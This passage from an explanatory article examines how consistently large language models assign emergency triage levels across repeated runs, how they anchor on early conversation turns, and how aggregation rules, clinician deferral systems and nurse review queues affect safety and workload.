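The most consistent prompt had an average gap of 0.36 levels between its most and least urgent runs, but its accuracy was only 54.4%. Two prompts with slightly larger gaps, 0.46 and 0.49, were right about 72% of the time. The least consistent prompt was also the least accurate, at 46.7%. A hospital that chose its prompt by consistency alone would have picked the second least accurate one. These results come from GPT-4, which is now obsolete, but the same comparison is easy to run on a current model.

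### Fixing the level too early

A model can keep assigning a patient the same wrong ESI level if it relies too heavily on what the patient says first. Srirag and colleagues tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They used 425 nurse-patient conversations that language models generated from hospital records and 50 that clinicians wrote. The models assigned an ESI level after the first four turns, which covered the patient's main complaint, and again at four later points.

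The models had weighted kappas of 0.59 to 0.70 when given the complete hospital record, compared with 0.32 to 0.47 after the first four turns of the simulated conversations and 0.33 to 0.46 at the end. The later turns therefore brought almost no overall improvement. Removing later turns also made little difference, while removing the opening turns changed the results at every point. The models did better on conversations clinicians had written, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.63 at the end, but the later turns again brought no clear gain.

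The models found the relevant facts but didn't use them to correct the triage level. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified an average of 3.8 warning signs in the later turns for the most urgent patients, compared with 1.8 for the least urgent. But in the four open models, the probability of the right level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value as the conversation went on.

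Suppose the man with pain in his side mentions near the end of the call that he has fainted twice. If the words "pain in my side" have effectively fixed the model's choice of level, ten runs may all give him level 3. Srirag and colleagues did not report agreement between runs on individual patients, but they tested a majority vote over five runs. At the end of the simulated conversations, the vote had a lower kappa than a single greedy answer for five of the six models and about the same for GPT-5.5. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* describes how an early impression that a patient is stable can also bias a nurse towards a less urgent level.

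Srirag and colleagues also let the models either assign a level or wait for more of the conversation at each point. Most models assigned a level a quarter or half of the way through the remaining turns. Three emergency clinicians usually waited longer on a sample of 50 simulated conversations. Their kappas were between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model reached 0.30. The option to wait is of little use if a model assigns a level before it has enough information.

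### Answers that don't fit the options

Sometimes the right triage level depends on a missing fact, and a model that has to answer with a single letter cannot indicate this. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 60 cases in two formats. One offered four lettered options, ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department, and the other let the models answer in their own words. The clinical text was identical in both.

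When answering in free text, Gemma 3 12B gave conditional answers in four cases and Qwen3-8B in two. One answer recommended the emergency department if the patient's blood pressure was above 180/120, a same-day clinic visit if it was between 140 and 180, and a review within two weeks otherwise. A clinician judged three of Gemma's four conditional answers appropriate. With lettered options, all ten runs on such a patient might choose the same letter, and that agreement would hide the need for a blood pressure reading.

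These conditional answers did not explain why accuracy differed between the two formats. Free text raised the smaller Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55% to 72% but lowered the 12B version's from 82% to 72%. When judges had to convert the 12B model's four conditional answers into letters, all four counted as correct. Most disagreements between the formats involved neighbouring levels of care.

A developer can make deferral visible by adding an option such as "cannot decide without more information" and asking the model to name what is missing. If the model chooses that option in three of ten runs and names blood pressure, the nurse knows to check it. The study used one greedy answer per case, so it does not show how consistently a model would choose such an option.

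### The majority level or the most urgent one?

When runs disagree about urgency, the most common answer can be misleading. Suppose four of ten runs recommend home care, three the emergency department and three an ambulance. The most common answer is home care, although six of the ten answers involve going to hospital. The median, or middle answer when all ten are ordered by urgency, is the emergency department.

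A more cautious rule is to take the most urgent level that any run gives. If each run has a chance $p$ of raising an alarm and the $n$ runs are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a model recognises one patient's emergency in 20% of its runs and raises a false alarm about another patient in 5%. The table shows how often each rule would treat each patient as an emergency.

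| Rule | Real emergency | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 5% |
| At least three of five runs | 6% | 0.1% |
| At least two of five runs | 26% | 2% |
| Any of five runs | 67% | 23% |
| Any of ten runs | 89% | 40% |

Majority voting almost always discards the correct warning. Taking the most urgent of five runs catches it two-thirds of the time, but more than quadruples the false alarm rate. Under this rule, adding runs makes the system more cautious as well as making the estimate more precise, so the number of runs has to stay fixed.

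The trade-off depends on how common such emergencies are. Suppose 100 callers include five with emergencies that the model flags in 20% of runs, and 95 others whom it wrongly flags in 5% of runs. Switching from following the majority of five runs to following the most urgent of the five would catch about three more emergencies and send about 21 more people to hospital unnecessarily. That is worthwhile if missing an emergency does more than seven times as much harm as an unnecessary visit. A service can reduce unnecessary visits by having a nurse call back when only a minority of runs flag an emergency, instead of sending all those callers to hospital.

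In the urological cases that Cai and colleagues ran three times each, the choice would have affected two models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended less than emergency care in five of its 75 runs on true emergencies, spread over three cases. A two-out-of-three vote on whether the patient needed emergency care would have missed one or two of those cases. Taking the most urgent answer would have missed at most one and caused no false alarms, because Claude never recommended emergency care for the other patients. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended emergency care in every run on a true emergency, but raised three false alarms in its 75 runs on the other cases. Taking its most urgent answer would have sent between one and three of those 25 patients to the emergency department without preventing any missed emergency.

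The direction of a model's errors therefore matters as much as their number. The plain model's main fault in the telephone study was that it often recommended care that was too urgent, and taking the most urgent answer from its runs would have made this worse. Cai and colleagues also point out that a rule sending everybody to the emergency department would miss no emergencies in their test but be right only half the time.

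A hospital also has to decide which of two patients with similar needs goes first. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had models compare emergency patients in pairs and combined the results into a ranking. A model can contradict itself within one run by putting patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Llama contradicted itself least, but Qwen's final rankings changed least between runs, so a hospital would need to check both. Passing both checks wouldn't show that a ranking is medically sound, because a program that always ranked patients alphabetically would pass too.

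### Deferral systems tested in medicine

Most medical deferral systems have worked with diagnostic images rather than triage notes. In 2023, researchers at Google and their colleagues published CoDoC, which uses the confidence scores of an existing diagnostic program. It learns from past cases at which scores clinicians did better than the program, then passes new cases with those scores to clinicians and leaves the rest to the program. On stored breast-screening records from the United Kingdom, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% without increasing the share of cancers missed, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

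Better estimates of uncertainty can reduce the number of deferrals. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an uncertainty estimate to a system that learns when to defer, in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs, their system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for a system without the estimate. Both had an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that falls with missed cases and false alarms. For scarring of the liver, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that selective deferral reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the program was better at diagnosing early scarring, so each could take the cases they handled well.

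These results come from past cases, so no patient's care depended on them. The MASAI trial tested triage prospectively in Swedish breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which a program first scored each scan for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the others. This cut readings by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it. The trial's 2026 results also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

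The MASAI threshold determined whether one or two readers checked a scan, and the program never cleared a scan alone. A triage service could copy that design by having one nurse briefly check every recommendation and a second nurse check those on which the runs disagree. None of these medical systems used repeated runs of a language model as its confidence score, so their workload savings can't be used to estimate the savings for a service that does.

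### While the patient waits

In medical imaging, a program can often set aside an unfamiliar scan for a person to read. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* says that going back to manual reading is typically manageable when only a small subset of cases needs it. An emergency patient's condition, unlike a scan, can change during the wait.

Even a modest deferral rate can cause long waits. Suppose a telephone service receives 30 calls an hour and has one nurse to review the deferred ones, at an average of eight minutes each. If it defers 20% of calls, the plain model's flip rate in the telephone study, the nurse has six reviews an hour, or 48 minutes of work. But calls arrive in clusters and some reviews take longer than others. If both vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review begins. With $\lambda = 6$ deferred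 calls an hour and a nurse who can complete $\mu = 7.5$, it is

$$W = \frac{\lambda/\mu}{\mu-\lambda} = \frac{0.8}{1.5} = 0.53 \text{ hours}$$

That is 32 minutes. If the service deferred 26% of calls, which is the flip rate with web search, the nurse would get more than an hour of work every hour, and the queue would keep growing.

The service therefore needs a safe default level of care that applies from when the system defers until a nurse decides. The most urgent level that any run gave is a reasonable choice. If seven runs send a patient to the emergency department and three recommend home care, the patient goes to the department, and a nurse there can change the decision. For a caller with milder symptoms, the default might be to stay on the line and answer questions about breathing, bleeding and consciousness. The default also needs a time limit, after which the call goes to another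 nurse or the caller gets the more urgent advice.

Waiting also changes the deferral threshold. If $D$ is the expected harm from the delay and the nurse never errs, Chow's rule becomes

$$p > \frac{C_r + D}{C_e}$$

Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to an error, 2 to a review, and 6 to the delay, because deferred callers have to wait. The system should then defer only cases with more than an 8% chance of error. If a safe default reduces the loss from delay to 1, the threshold drops to 3%, and the system can pass many more doubtful cases to the nurse. The service then has to check that she can handle them, because a longer queue would increase the loss from delay again.
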